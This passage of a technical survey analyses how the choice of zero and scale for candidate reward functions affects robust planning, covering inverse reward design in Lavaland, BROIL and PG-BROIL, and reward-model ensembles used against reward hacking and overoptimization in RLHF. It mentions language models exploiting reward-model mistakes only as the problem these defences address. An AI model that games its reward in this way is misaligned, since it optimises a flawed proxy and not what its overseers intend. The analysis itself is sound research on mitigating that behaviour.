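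*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) has a similar result for choosing treatments from data in which unmeasured factors influenced who received them. The cautious rule keeps the baseline decision for a person if their range of possible treatment effects includes zero.

A recent method against reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a proxy but badly on the true reward, also sets its zero at a reference policy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) take the worst case over all reward functions that have a given correlation with the proxy under that policy. They give every candidate a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the same policy. They correctly call fixing these two values harmless, because other shared values would only shift and rescale the worst-case scores. But giving all candidates the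 same mean and variance is itself a choice of zero and scale. If each candidate kept its own mean, the planner could choose a different policy.

### Three reference points

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors tried three ways of choosing c_i.

Setting the features of the initial state to zero gives staying there zero reward under every candidate reward function. When the robot is very unsure about the reward, it stays where it is or tries to. This is sensible if the robot starts somewhere safe. A robot that starts on lava would stay on the lava unless every sampled reward function favoured leaving.

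Setting c_i to w_i·φ̃ makes the training feature counts, φ̃, the reference point instead. An unsure robot then tries to reproduce the mix of features that the proxy would have produced in training. The thesis compares this to falling back on imitation learning, and later methods use a human demonstrator's behaviour as the reference point. But φ̃ comes from the training environment, and the test environment may have no trajectory that matches it. In that case, no trajectory is guaranteed to score zero under every candidate reward, and the robot picks the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall.

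The remaining option is the logarithm of a normalizing constant,

c_i = log ∫ exp(w_i·φ(ξ)) dξ,

where the integral runs over all trajectories. The score w_i·φ(ξ) − c_i is then the log probability of ξ for an agent that favours trajectories exponentially by their reward. An unsure robot has no fixed behaviour to fall back on. It looks for a trajectory that compares reasonably well with the alternatives under every candidate.

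This c_i behaves like a smoothed maximum. When rewards differ a lot, it is close to the best available reward, and the score is close to minus the regret. When they differ only a little, it is close to the average reward plus the same constant for every candidate. Rescaling a candidate therefore changes both its unit and where its zero lies relative to its best and average trajectories.

The dirt and lava example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the robot starts on dirt and the training trajectory also used dirt.

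| What the planner subtracts | Dirt under the two candidates | Lava under the two candidates | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1 | −3, 7 | dirt |
| Reward for the lava cell | 4, −6 | 0, 0 | lava |
| Reward for the initial state, or for training feature counts | 0, 0 | −4, 6 | dirt |
| Log normalizing constant | 0.0, −6.0 | −4.0, 0.0 | lava |

With the log normalizing constant, the robot enters the lava because missing a possible gain of 6 counts as worse than risking a loss of 4. This is a poor rule when the loss could destroy the robot, though it may be reasonable for a choice between two investments.

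In a preliminary comparison on the two simple versions of Lavaland, training feature counts worked best. The researchers think this is because the training and test maps are so similar that, despite the new terrain, the robot can usually find a trajectory like those available in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. For example, a robot that moved from a garden to a factory might not be able to do anything comparable to its training behaviour.

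In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) let the task determine the reference point. They minimize the worst loss over all reward functions that fit the data. For planning, the loss is the gap from the best policy, and for imitation, it is the gap from the imitated policy. A constant added to the reward cancels in both. They also restrict every reward to between 0 and 1, which limits how far the units can differ.

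### A minimum at every step

The planner can take the minimum once for the whole trajectory, so that the same candidate supplies all the rewards:

max over ξ of min over i of w_i·φ(ξ).

It can also take a new minimum in every state:

max over ξ of the sum over t of min over i of w_i·φ(s_t).

The per-step version is more conservative because each state can have a different worst candidate, so the sum of the minimums is never above the lowest total. It is also easier to compute, because the lowest reward in each state defines a single new reward function that ordinary planning methods can handle. The per-trajectory version requires linear programming.

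In the preliminary comparison, the biggest difference came from whether the minimum was taken at each step or over the whole trajectory, and the per-step version was substantially more robust. The researchers suspect this is because they used a limited sample of weights. Suppose a route crosses five unfamiliar terrain types, and each sampled reward function has an independent 50 per cent chance of rating each type as bad. Counting all five as bad in the whole-trajectory version requires a single sample that rates them all that way, and with ten samples the chance of having one is about 27 per cent. The per-step version can use a different sample for each type, and the chance that every type is rated as bad by at least one sample is over 99 per cent.

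The extra caution can stop a robot from doing its job. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) tested the per-step minimum with 10 and 100 samples on 12 × 12 grids, and compared it with subtracting the variance of the sampled rewards, multiplied by 1 or 100, from their average. A multiplier of 1 gave the best balance of reward and certainty. With 100 samples or a multiplier of 100, the robot tended to stay close to its starting point, an example of what Liampas calls "blindness to success".

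A planner that penalizes variance also needs a reference point. In the original encoding of the lava example, the variance is 0 for dirt and 25 for lava. Subtracting lava's features swaps these numbers, so this planner also switches from dirt to lava.

Potential shaping causes a further problem for the per-step version. When one candidate supplies all the rewards, its potentials cancel along the trajectory and leave a constant. Now suppose the minimum comes from candidate i at one step and candidate j at the next, with shaping potentials Φ_i and Φ_j. If s is the state between the two steps, the first step contributes γΦ_i(s) and the second contributes −γΦ_j(s), apart from a common discount factor. What remains is

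γ[Φ_i(s) − Φ_j(s)].

This depends on which state the agent visits, so it can change the ranking of policies.

This can happen even when the candidate reward functions are equivalent. Suppose an agent can reach a goal through x or y, and rewards are undiscounted. Under R1, the route through x earns 3 on its second step and the route through y earns nothing. R2 is R1 shaped with a potential of 5 at x and 0 everywhere else.

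| Step | R1 | R2 | Lower reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to x | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| x to goal | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Total through x | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Total through y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under both candidates, the return of x is 3 higher than that of y, but the per-step planner chooses y. Subtracting a reference policy's return from each candidate can't help, because each route already has the same return under both candidates.

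Putting both rewards into a canonical form before taking the minimum solves this case, since R1 and R2 then become identical. If the candidates still differ in canonical form, the choice of form can matter, because EPIC and VAL add different potentials, and these need not cancel when the worst candidate changes from step to step. Lavaland mostly avoids the problem because its rewards depend only on the features of each cell, which leaves little room for shaping, but a neural network that assigns rewards to whole transitions is not restricted in this way.

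## Bayesian robust imitation learning: measuring each reward against the demonstrator

In imitation learning, an agent learns from demonstrations instead of a written reward function, so the demonstrator's behavior is an obvious reference point. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) build this reference point into a method called BROIL. It takes a probability distribution over reward functions and looks for a policy that balances average return against return in the worst part of the distribution. They consider a full worst case too cautious for many jobs. A self-driving car should treat a strange object on the road as a hazard, but a vacuuming robot can be less careful about an unfamiliar floor pattern.

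The distribution usually comes from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that in state s the demonstrator chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the return, under a candidate reward function, from taking a and then acting optimally, and β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. The method raises the probability of candidates under which the demonstrated actions are likely. Shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in s, which leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Demonstrations therefore provide no information about a candidate's offset.

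### The mean of the worst tail

BROIL measures risk by conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at level α is the average of the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. Each outcome is a policy's return under one sampled reward function, averaged over chance events in the environment. The worst outcomes therefore come from unfavourable reward functions rather than from chance events.

Suppose a policy has these returns under ten equally likely reward functions:

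−10, 0, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9.

The average is 4. At α = 0.8, the tail holds the two lowest returns, so the CVaR is −5. A simpler measure, value at risk, is only the cut-off where the tail ends, which is 4 here. If the lowest return were −100 instead of −10, the value at risk would still be 4, but the CVaR would fall to −50. Value at risk is also much harder to optimize.

BROIL maximizes

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR,

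where the user chooses λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 only the average counts, and at λ = 0 only the tail. If the tail is no larger than the probability of a single sample, CVaR is the lowest return and λ = 0 gives maximin. With 2,000 samples and α = 0.95, the tail holds 100 reward functions.

A linear program can solve this because CVaR has an equivalent definition as a maximum over a number σ:

CVaR = max over σ of σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α),

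where X is the return. In the example, σ = 4 gives shortfalls of 14 and 4 for the two lowest returns. Their contribution to the expectation is 1.8, and 4 − 1.8/0.2 is −5 again.

The program's variables are the policy's visitation frequencies, the number σ and one shortfall for each sampled reward function. One set of constraints makes the frequencies consistent with the starting distribution and the transition probabilities. Another requires each shortfall to be at least zero and at least σ minus the return under its reward function. Returns are linear in the frequencies, so the whole program is linear. Dividing each frequency by the total for its state gives the policy, which may randomize. Solving the program for a grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop.

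### Two objectives

Brown and his co-authors apply this objective to two different quantities. The robust version uses the return itself, J_i(π), under each sampled reward function R_i. The baseline regret version uses

J_i(π) − J_i(π_E),

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. Despite the name, higher values are better.

Subtracting the demonstrator's return cancels the offset that shaping adds to R_i, as subtracting any reference policy's return would, but it doesn't remove the scale of R_i. Multiplying R_i by 10 still multiplies the difference by 10.

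In practice, the planner has a few demonstrated trajectories rather than the demonstrator's policy, so it estimates J_i(π_E) from the features along those trajectories. For the offsets to cancel exactly, the demonstrations must have the same distribution of starting states as the planner's task and continue to a terminal state with zero potential. Suppose the potential is 5 where the demonstration starts and averages 2 over the planner's starting states. Shaping then lowers the demonstrator's estimated return by 5 and the policy's return by 2, so the policy's return minus the demonstrator's rises by 3.

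The choice between the two objectives matters only for the tail. In the average, the demonstrator's return doesn't depend on the policy, so it can be dropped, as Brown and colleagues note. In the tail, subtracting the demonstrator's return gives a milder form of the rule for reference policies in inverse reward design. With λ = 0, a policy beats the demonstrator if its average gain over the worst 5 per cent of reward functions is positive, even if it loses under some of them.

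BROIL also rewards a policy for doing better than the demonstrator. Lazzati and Metelli instead use the absolute difference between the policy's return and the demonstrator's as their imitation loss, so outperforming the demonstrator counts as an error.

### The same demonstration, different routes

The two objectives led to different behaviour in a small grid of white and red cells with an exit in the bottom right corner. The agent saw one demonstration, in which the demonstrator crossed only white cells and then left the grid. This suggests that red is worse than white and that leaving is good, but it doesn't show how bad red is. From the top right, the shortest way out crosses red cells. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from the distribution and set α to 0.95.

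With λ = 0, the robust policy took a shortcut through a red cell, while the baseline regret policy avoided red cells completely. As λ rose, the baseline regret policy shifted toward the shortcut, and at λ = 1 both policies took it.

A simplified version shows why. The detour crosses four white cells, as the demonstrator did, and the shortcut crosses one white and one red. Reward function A gives −0.6 for white and −0.8 for red, and B gives −0.28 and −0.96. This version ignores discounting and assumes the tail contains only the worse of the two reward functions.

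| Route | Return under A, B | Lowest return | Return minus demonstrator's under A, B | Lowest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | −2.4, −1.12 | −2.4 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | −1.4, −1.24 | −1.4 | 1.0, −0.12 | −0.12 |

The robust objective puts the most emphasis on A, which penalises every step heavily, so the objective favours the shorter route. The subtraction removes penalties that the demonstrator also incurred. The remaining risk is that red is much worse than white, so the agent stays on white. In general, uncertainty about a feature's weight drops out of the difference if the policy and the demonstrator encounter that feature equally often.

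Both answers are reasonable. The robust policy limits the total penalty, while the other policy limits how much worse the agent can do than the demonstrator. The second policy is safer if the demonstrator avoided red for a good reason, but overcautious if the demonstrator just had no need to cross it.

Brown and colleagues also compared BROIL with two older methods. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning does not account for risk. LPAL, like BROIL, subtracts the demonstrator's return, but it takes the worst case over all feature weights up to a given size, however badly they fit the demonstration. Since the negative of every allowed reward function is also allowed, LPAL can only try to match the demonstrator's features, and its policy sometimes takes a long time to leave the grid. BROIL did better than both, on average and in the tail. However, the test used the same distribution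 that BROIL had optimized for, with no separate true reward function, so BROIL was almost guaranteed to do well.

### Why the sampled rewards have length one

In the grid experiment, each reward function is a vector of feature weights, and the sampler rescales every vector to an L2 norm of 1. Brown and colleagues do this because earlier work did and because scaling a reward function doesn't affect the optimal policy. The second reason holds for a single reward function, but BROIL computes an average and a tail risk over many reward functions, and both depend on the functions' relative scales.

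Shaping also changes the effect of the rescaling. In the first example of maximin, R2 gave rewards of 0, 7 and 10 to three options, and shaping could raise these to 10, 17 and 20. With one weight per option, the original and shaped reward vectors have lengths of about 12.2 and 28.1. After dividing by these lengths, the gap between the best and worst options is 0.82 for the original and 0.36 for the shaped version. Subtracting the demonstrator's return afterwards removes the offset but doesn't restore the gap. STARC avoids this by removing shaping before it divides by the norm. The grid has only two feature weights, which leaves much less room for shaping.

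Demonstrations carry some information about scale. Multiplying a reward function by 10 has the same effect on the choice probabilities as multiplying β by 10, and both mean that the demonstrator makes fewer mistakes. Setting every length to 1 and β to 10 therefore fixes the demonstrator's reliability by assumption. Brown and colleagues report similar results for other values of β, but note that a large β makes the robust policy copy all the demonstrated actions. With β at 10, the policy differs from the demonstration in one state.

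The other experiment didn't need rescaling because its reward functions already shared a unit. In it, a factory decides whether to replace parts in machines that pass through four stages of ageing. Doing nothing has a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one, especially for older machines. There was no demonstrator, so only the robust objective applied, with 2,000 sampled cost functions and α = 0.99. The policy never replaced parts at λ = 1, but at λ = 0 it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always in the fourth.

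### Which reward function fills the tail

Two equally likely reward functions, R1 and R2, are enough to show how scale affects baseline regret. Policy P gains 2 over the demonstrator under R1 and 3 under R2. Policy Q gains 4 under R1 and 1 under R2. The tail covers at most half the probability, so CVaR is the lower of the two gains.

| R2 multiplied by | Gains of P under R1, R2 | Gains of Q under R1, R2 | Tail for P | Tail for Q | Best mix for CVaR |
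|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 1 | R1 | R2 | Q a quarter of the time |
| 10 | 2, 30 | 4, 10 | R1 | R1 | always Q |
| 0.1 | 2, 0.3 | 4, 0.1 | R2 | R2 | always P |

When R2 is ten times larger, its gains are too big to appear in the tail, so only R1 affects the plan, and when R2 is ten times smaller, only R2 does. Losses have the opposite effect, as they do under minimax regret, because enlarging R2 makes its losses fill the tail.

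Multiplying R2 by 10 also changes the average gains, from 2.5 for both P and Q to 16 for P and 7 for Q. P is then better on average, but Q is better in the tail. The same λ can therefore represent very different attitudes to risk, depending on how the sampler scaled the rewards.

### A version that learns by trial

The linear program needs a finite set of states and known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with a policy gradient method, PG-BROIL, which improves a neural-network policy in small steps using the policy's own trajectories. At each update, PG-BROIL scores the same trajectories under every sampled reward function, which takes more computation but no extra experience in the environment. It then finds σ and gives extra weight to the reward functions in the tail. With λ = 0.5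 and α = 0.95, a reward function in the tail counts 21 times as much as an equally probable one outside it.

The paper derives an update for baseline regret but uses plain returns in all its experiments, so it doesn't test whether subtracting the demonstrator's return helps in larger environments.

In a navigation task, the researchers set the candidate reward functions by hand. Entering a grey area could be worth −500, −40, 0, 40 or 50, with probabilities of 5, 5, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, for an average of 5. The agent went straight through the area when λ was high and almost entirely avoided it when λ was low. Training became unstable near λ = 0, where the policy had a worse average and a worse tail than the policy for λ = 0.2. Since α was 0.96, the tail covered only 4 per cent of the probability, so the −500 candidate, with its 5 per cent, fills the whole tail for any policy that enters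 the area.

Rescaling these candidates to unit length would have changed the task. Each has a weight of 1 on squared distance to the goal and its own value for the grey area, so values of −500 and −40 would both have become about −1, and the possible disaster would no longer have stood out.

In other experiments, the reward functions were inferred from preferences between demonstrations. The table compares PG-BROIL with Bayesian REX, which uses the same kind of inference but maximizes the average reward function. TrashBot has to collect rubbish without entering a grey border, and a robot arm has to reach a target without crossing a region that no demonstration entered.

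| Task | Result | Bayesian REX | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot (λ = 0.8) | Rubbish collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot (λ = 0.8) | Steps in grey border | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Robot arm (λ = 0.15) | Steps in uncertain region | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Robot arm (λ = 0.15) | Steps at target | 94.5 | 102.0 |

In TrashBot, the average reward function gave about as much weight to being in the white area as to collecting rubbish, so the agent had little reason to collect any. Many of the sampled reward functions penalized being in the white area, so a policy that also had to do well under those couldn't rely on staying there. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while five other methods scored 1.7 or less.

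These differences are large, but Javed and colleagues reported the best λ they found for TrashBot and Boxing, and the robot arm and Boxing results come from three training runs each. A second TrashBot result in the appendix has 2.0 steps in the border instead of 0.1. The paper also scales weights in two ways without explaining either choice. The robot arm's weights have an L2 norm of 1, while the appendix describes an L1 norm of 1. With three features, switching from L2 to L1 shrinks a reward function with equal weights by a factor of about 1.7 but doesn't change one that uses a single feature.

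### A Gaussian prior instead of a fixed length

Sampling the reward functions remained slow, because the sampler has to solve a planning problem for each candidate. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by inferring a distribution over the values Q(s, a) and calculating the rewards from them, which is much easier than the reverse. The method, QVIRL, can learn from the raw pixels of Atari games. It uses a Gaussian prior that makes extreme rewards improbable, rather than forcing every reward function to the same length. This prior favours some shaped and rescaled versions of a reward function over others without ruling any out.

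Bajgar and colleagues compared policies optimized for the average return with policies optimized for the worst 10 per cent of returns (the tail) on 100 random grids, without a demonstrator baseline. With QVIRL, optimizing the tail instead of the average raised the tail return only from 49.0 to 49.7, while the average return fell from 106.4 to 89.6. With a slower and more accurate sampler, the tail return rose from 59.9 to 62.1 and the average fell from 112.1 to 107.7. The standard errors of the tail returns are between 2 and 4, so the evidence for a benefit is weak. They suggest that QVIRL approximates the tail of the distribution less accurately than its average.

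They scale the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 100 under each grid's true reward function, then apply the same conversion to all the reward functions sampled for that grid. The random policy therefore scores 5.4 on average over the samples and −17.1 in the tail. Both numbers would be 0 if they set the random policy to 0 under each sampled reward function separately. The common conversion makes different grids easier to compare, but it doesn't affect which policy the planner chooses within a grid.

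## Reward-model ensembles: the constant that preference data leave open

BROIL draws its candidate reward functions from a probability distribution. For language models, developers can get a set of candidates by training a reward model several times. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit the reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to write responses that score highly. The language model often learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Separately trained reward models may make different mistakes, so one remedy is to score each response with an ensemble of them and use the lowest score.

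### What comparisons determine

The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers response y2 to y1 with probability

σ(r(x, y2) − r(x, y1)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 between the scores means even odds, and a gap of 1 means y2 is preferred about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

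The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. If we add a constant C(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, the constant cancels and the reward model fits the data equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". Reward-model data normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant. When all the compared items come from a single list, only one constant is free, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes it by requiring all the scores to sum to zero.

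Adding C(x) to the reward is potential shaping in a one-step task. The prompt is the starting state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends after it. If the prompt has potential −C(x) and the end state has potential zero, shaping adds γ × 0 + C(x) = C(x) to the reward for every response. The return of every policy therefore rises by the average of C(x) over prompts.

Unlike a bare ranking, the comparisons also determine a unit. Doubling all the scores would turn the 73 per cent into 88 per cent, which the data can contradict. But this unit depends on how consistently people choose. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the model in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* by assuming that annotators judge each response with some error and the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution of standard width. If the real distribution is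 twice as wide, the fitted gaps between scores are half as large. A small gap can therefore mean that people care little about the difference between two responses or that they judge it carelessly.

### How the constant changes the lowest score

Suppose three reward models score a plain response and a padded one. All three give the plain response 1. The first model wrongly gives the padded response 2.5, and the other two give it 0. Adding a constant to all of one model's scores doesn't change its predictions about people's choices, but it can change which response the ensemble selects. Each cell gives the combined score of the plain response, then that of the padded one.

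| Constants added to the three models | Minimum | Median | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.83 | 1, −0.35 |
| −5, 0, 0 | −4, −2.5 | 1, 0 | −0.67, −0.83 | −3.02, −2.01 |
| 0, 5, −5 | −4, −5 | 1, 2.5 | 1, 0.83 | −3.08, −3.42 |

In the top row, every rule selects the plain response. In the middle row, the fooled model has the lowest scores, so the minimum takes that model's scores and selects the padded response. In the bottom row, the fooled model's scores are in the middle, so the median, rather than the minimum, selects the padded response. The mean always selects the plain response, because the constants shift both responses' mean scores by the same amount.

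Subtracting the standard deviation is meant to penalize responses that the models disagree about. In the middle row, however, the constant of −5 moves the first model's score for the plain response from equal to the other two scores to 5 below them. Its score for the padded response goes from 2.5 above the others to 2.5 below. The penalty is therefore larger for the plain response, on which the models originally agreed.

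### A penalty that centres each pair

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, recognized this problem and changed how they trained their reward models. They point out that the minimum and the median are meaningless if different models choose different values of C(x). For each pair of responses, with y⁺ the preferred one and y⁻ the other, they add the penalty

η(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

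with η = 0.01. (The paper prints this term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximized, but it has to be subtracted to work as a penalty.) Scores of 7 and 5 fit a comparison exactly as well as scores of 1 and −1. The penalty is 144η for the first pair and zero for the second, so training favours the second.

The fit doesn't depend on C(x), so in principle even a very small η is enough to determine C(x). If annotators compared only one pair of responses to a prompt, the two scores end up equally far above and below zero. With several pairs, the scores of the compared responses average roughly zero.

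The zero is therefore the average quality of the responses that annotators saw for that prompt. A policy that picked one of those responses at random would score zero on average under every model, which makes it a reference policy. If all the responses in the data are bad, an equally bad new response also scores about zero. The penalty acts only on training prompts, so whether the same zero holds on new prompts depends on how well the network generalizes. The penalty doesn't set the unit, which still comes from the comparisons.

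To build their ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, using a different random seed for each copy. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Each ensemble combined five of these models, either all from different pretraining runs or all from the same one. The largest models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two of them from different pretraining runs scored the same 64 summaries, they gave the highest score to the same summary only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for two models from the same run.

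The table compares ways of combining five separately pretrained reward models in best-of-n selection, where the language model writes n responses and the ensemble picks one. For summaries n was 64, and for dialogue it was 32. Each number is the percentage of prompts for which a larger reward model scored the chosen response above an ordinary response from the same language model.

| Scoring rule | Summaries, smallest models | Summaries, largest models | Dialogue, smallest models | Dialogue, largest models |
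|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 68.5 | 85.3 | 72.7 | 77.9 |
| Minimum | 72.7 | 88.3 | 74.1 | 79.2 |
| Median | 71.5 | 88.9 | 74.9 | 79.8 |
| Mean | 72.1 | 90.0 | 75.2 | 81.6 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 89.5 | 74.8 | 79.7 |

The minimum beats a single model everywhere but is the worst way to combine the scores in three of the four columns. Eisenstein and colleagues judge it inferior overall, and their full RLHF results cover only the other three rules. They had already centred the models, so arbitrary constants are unlikely to explain its weaker results. A more likely explanation is that the minimum uses only one of the five scores for each response. The comparison can't show how much worse the minimum would do without centring.

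For another task, they trained models to judge whether individual summaries were consistent with their sources. Labels for individual examples fix the constant, so those models needed no penalty.

Centring also can't help when all the models make the same mistake. Every member of the ensemble scored lists too highly, so after RLHF on dialogue about half of the responses contained lists, compared with roughly 8 per cent in the preference data.

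### Taking the minimum of raw scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had more success optimizing the minimum of the models' outputs, which they call worst-case optimization. Their formula doesn't centre or rescale the outputs first. They argue that if at least one model doesn't overestimate the true reward, optimizing the minimum won't misdirect the language model. This argument requires a common zero, because adding 5 to all of a model's scores would make it overestimate the reward of every response without changing its predictions of people's choices.

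In the experiments, a large "gold" reward model labelled pairs of responses in place of human judges. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25 per cent of the labels at random to imitate human disagreement. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on the labels and used them to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses. Choosing by the lowest of the five scores caused no overoptimization, meaning that the gold score didn't fall as selection became stronger. Choosing by the mean score did cause overoptimization when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, using the lowest score prevented overoptimization only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.

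Differences between the models' constants probably didn't dominate these results. If they had, the same model would have given the minimum for every response to a prompt, and choices based on the minimum would have beaten those of the single models only about half the time, unless the lowest-scoring model happened to be a good one. With noisy labels, choices based on the minimum won 58.3 per cent of the time. The five models were likely to learn similar constants because they started from the same pretrained network, used the same data, and differed only in the order of the data and the initial weights of the layer that produces the score. Eisenstein and colleagues' separately pretrained models have less in common.

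The shared data and settings also kept the units similar. The gold model always labels the response it scores higher as preferred, so without label noise, a wider gap between the two rewards always fits the data better, and the final unit depends on when training stops. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the best gap for any pair is the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, no matter how much better one response is. Combining models trained with and without label noise would therefore mix units.

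Coste and colleagues also tested the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which won 58.2 per cent of the time. Unequal constants would affect this rule too, for the same reason as in the table of three models.

Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, used the minimum as a baseline for a new kind of reward model and normalized every reward model to a mean of zero after training. This removes one constant per model. But if a model's scores are 3 too high on one prompt and 3 too low on another, its mean may already be zero, and the minimum will still be distorted on both prompts.

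### Maximin over groups of annotators

The candidates can also represent people who want different things. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) fits one reward model to each group of annotators and trains a single language model for the worst-off group. The groups don't have to be known in advance. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's choices most probable, refits the models and repeats. This grouping depends only on differences between scores, so the free constants don't affect it.

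The constants do affect the training that follows. At each iteration, the algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that reward. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is the same for every group. The objective doesn't centre or rescale the groups' rewards, so adding 10 to one group's scores can stop the algorithm from ever treating that group as the worst off, even though the group's preferences haven't changed.

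The algorithm takes the minimum over expected rewards for the whole policy, so only each group's average constant matters. One correction per group would be enough, whereas an ensemble that takes the minimum for each response needs a correction for every prompt.

The unit also matters. Suppose group A prefers response a to response b 90 per cent of the time, and group B prefers b to a 60 per cent of the time. The fitted reward gaps are 2.20 and 0.41. If each group's less preferred response scores zero, and we ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model, maximin chooses b about 84 per cent of the time. It favours group B because that group's largest possible gain is smaller. This may be unfair to group A if group B's members care just as much but answer less consistently.

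If we instead set the zero halfway between the two responses, as Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty would, the scores are 1.10 and −1.10 for group A, and −0.20 and 0.20 for group B. The maximin policy is then to choose between the responses with equal probability, because any other mixture leaves one group below zero. The groups' choices are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which answer is fairer.

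Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method with a language model of 7 billion parameters and simulated annotators with conflicting preferences. Across three pairs of groups, the trained model's responses beat the starting model's 54.5 to 60.0 per cent of the time by each group's standards. With a single reward model trained on ten times as many annotators from one group as from the other, the win rate by the smaller group's standards was only 45 to 46 per cent. When the single model was trained on equal numbers from each group, the win rates were 52 to 56 per cent.

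So the method worked for both groups in these tests, whatever constants the reward models had. But win rates, unlike the training rewards, are comparable across groups, because 50 per cent always means as good as the starting model. Subtracting each group's average reward for the starting model's responses would give the training objective the same zero, though the groups' rewards could still be in different units.

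### What centring throws away

Comparisons don't determine C(x), but the value a trained network ends up with can still be informative. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied a task where this value matters, choosing the best 30 per cent of responses from a pool that covers many prompts, as a developer might when filtering training data. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt never changes the ranking of that prompt's responses, but it can change how many of them are selected.

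In their main test, people had rated four responses to each of 378 prompts for helpfulness, from 0 to 4. Using raw scores, six reward models selected sets with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then centred each model's scores by subtracting its average score for 12 separately generated responses to the same prompt. This lowered the average rating of the selected set for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

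Some prompts in the pool had better responses than others, and the raw scores partly reflected this. Centring shifted the selection from prompts with good responses towards prompts with poor ones. The resulting loss was 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three reward models trained on pairwise preferences, so their constants were informative even though the training objective did not determine them. The loss also depended on which language model wrote the reference responses.

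Raw scores are still unsafe for an ensemble minimum, because a network's constants can carry information about which prompts have good responses without matching another network's constants. Removing the constants does no harm when choosing among responses to one prompt, but it would matter for a system that declined to answer whenever its worst-case score fell below a threshold.

Many developers already standardize rewards within a prompt because their training method does it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. This removes both C(x) and the unit. But if the ensemble takes the minimum of raw scores first, standardizing afterward can't fix any ranking error this causes. In the middle row of the three-model table, the minimum ranks the padded response above the plain one, and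 subtracting a mean and dividing by a positive number preserves that order.

Standardizing each model's scores before taking the minimum avoids this, but dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the differences between a model's scores. Suppose one model gives two responses 4 and 0, and another gives them 1.00 and 1.01. After centring alone, the scores are 2 and −2 for the first model and −0.005 and 0.005 for the second, so the first response has a much higher minimum (−0.005) than the second (−2). After division by the standard deviation, the scores are 1 and −1 for the first model and −1 and 1 for the second, and the two responses tie because the second model's difference of 0.01 now counts as much as the first model's difference of 4.

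This kind of standardization would remove the differences in average reward that MaxMin-RLHF uses to find the worst-off group. If we standardize each group's rewards over the current policy's own responses, every group's average is zero, however badly the policy serves that group. Using a fixed set of reference responses to set the zero would avoid this.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) encountered the same limit in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, where they wanted a language model to give equally good answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. GRPO standardizes the rewards for each prompt separately, so it never compares rewards between the two prompts. Comparing the average raw rewards doesn't work either, because the gap between them depends on the two prompts' constants, which preference data don't determine.

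They solve this by scoring both sets of responses under the same prompt. To compare answers written for a man with answers written for a woman, they change the gendered words in the first set and score all the answers under the woman's prompt. Any constant attached to that prompt then shifts both averages equally. They repeat the comparison under the man's prompt. This works because the responses to one prompt also make sense as responses to the other, which is rarely true of two unrelated prompts.

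### Data that determine the constant

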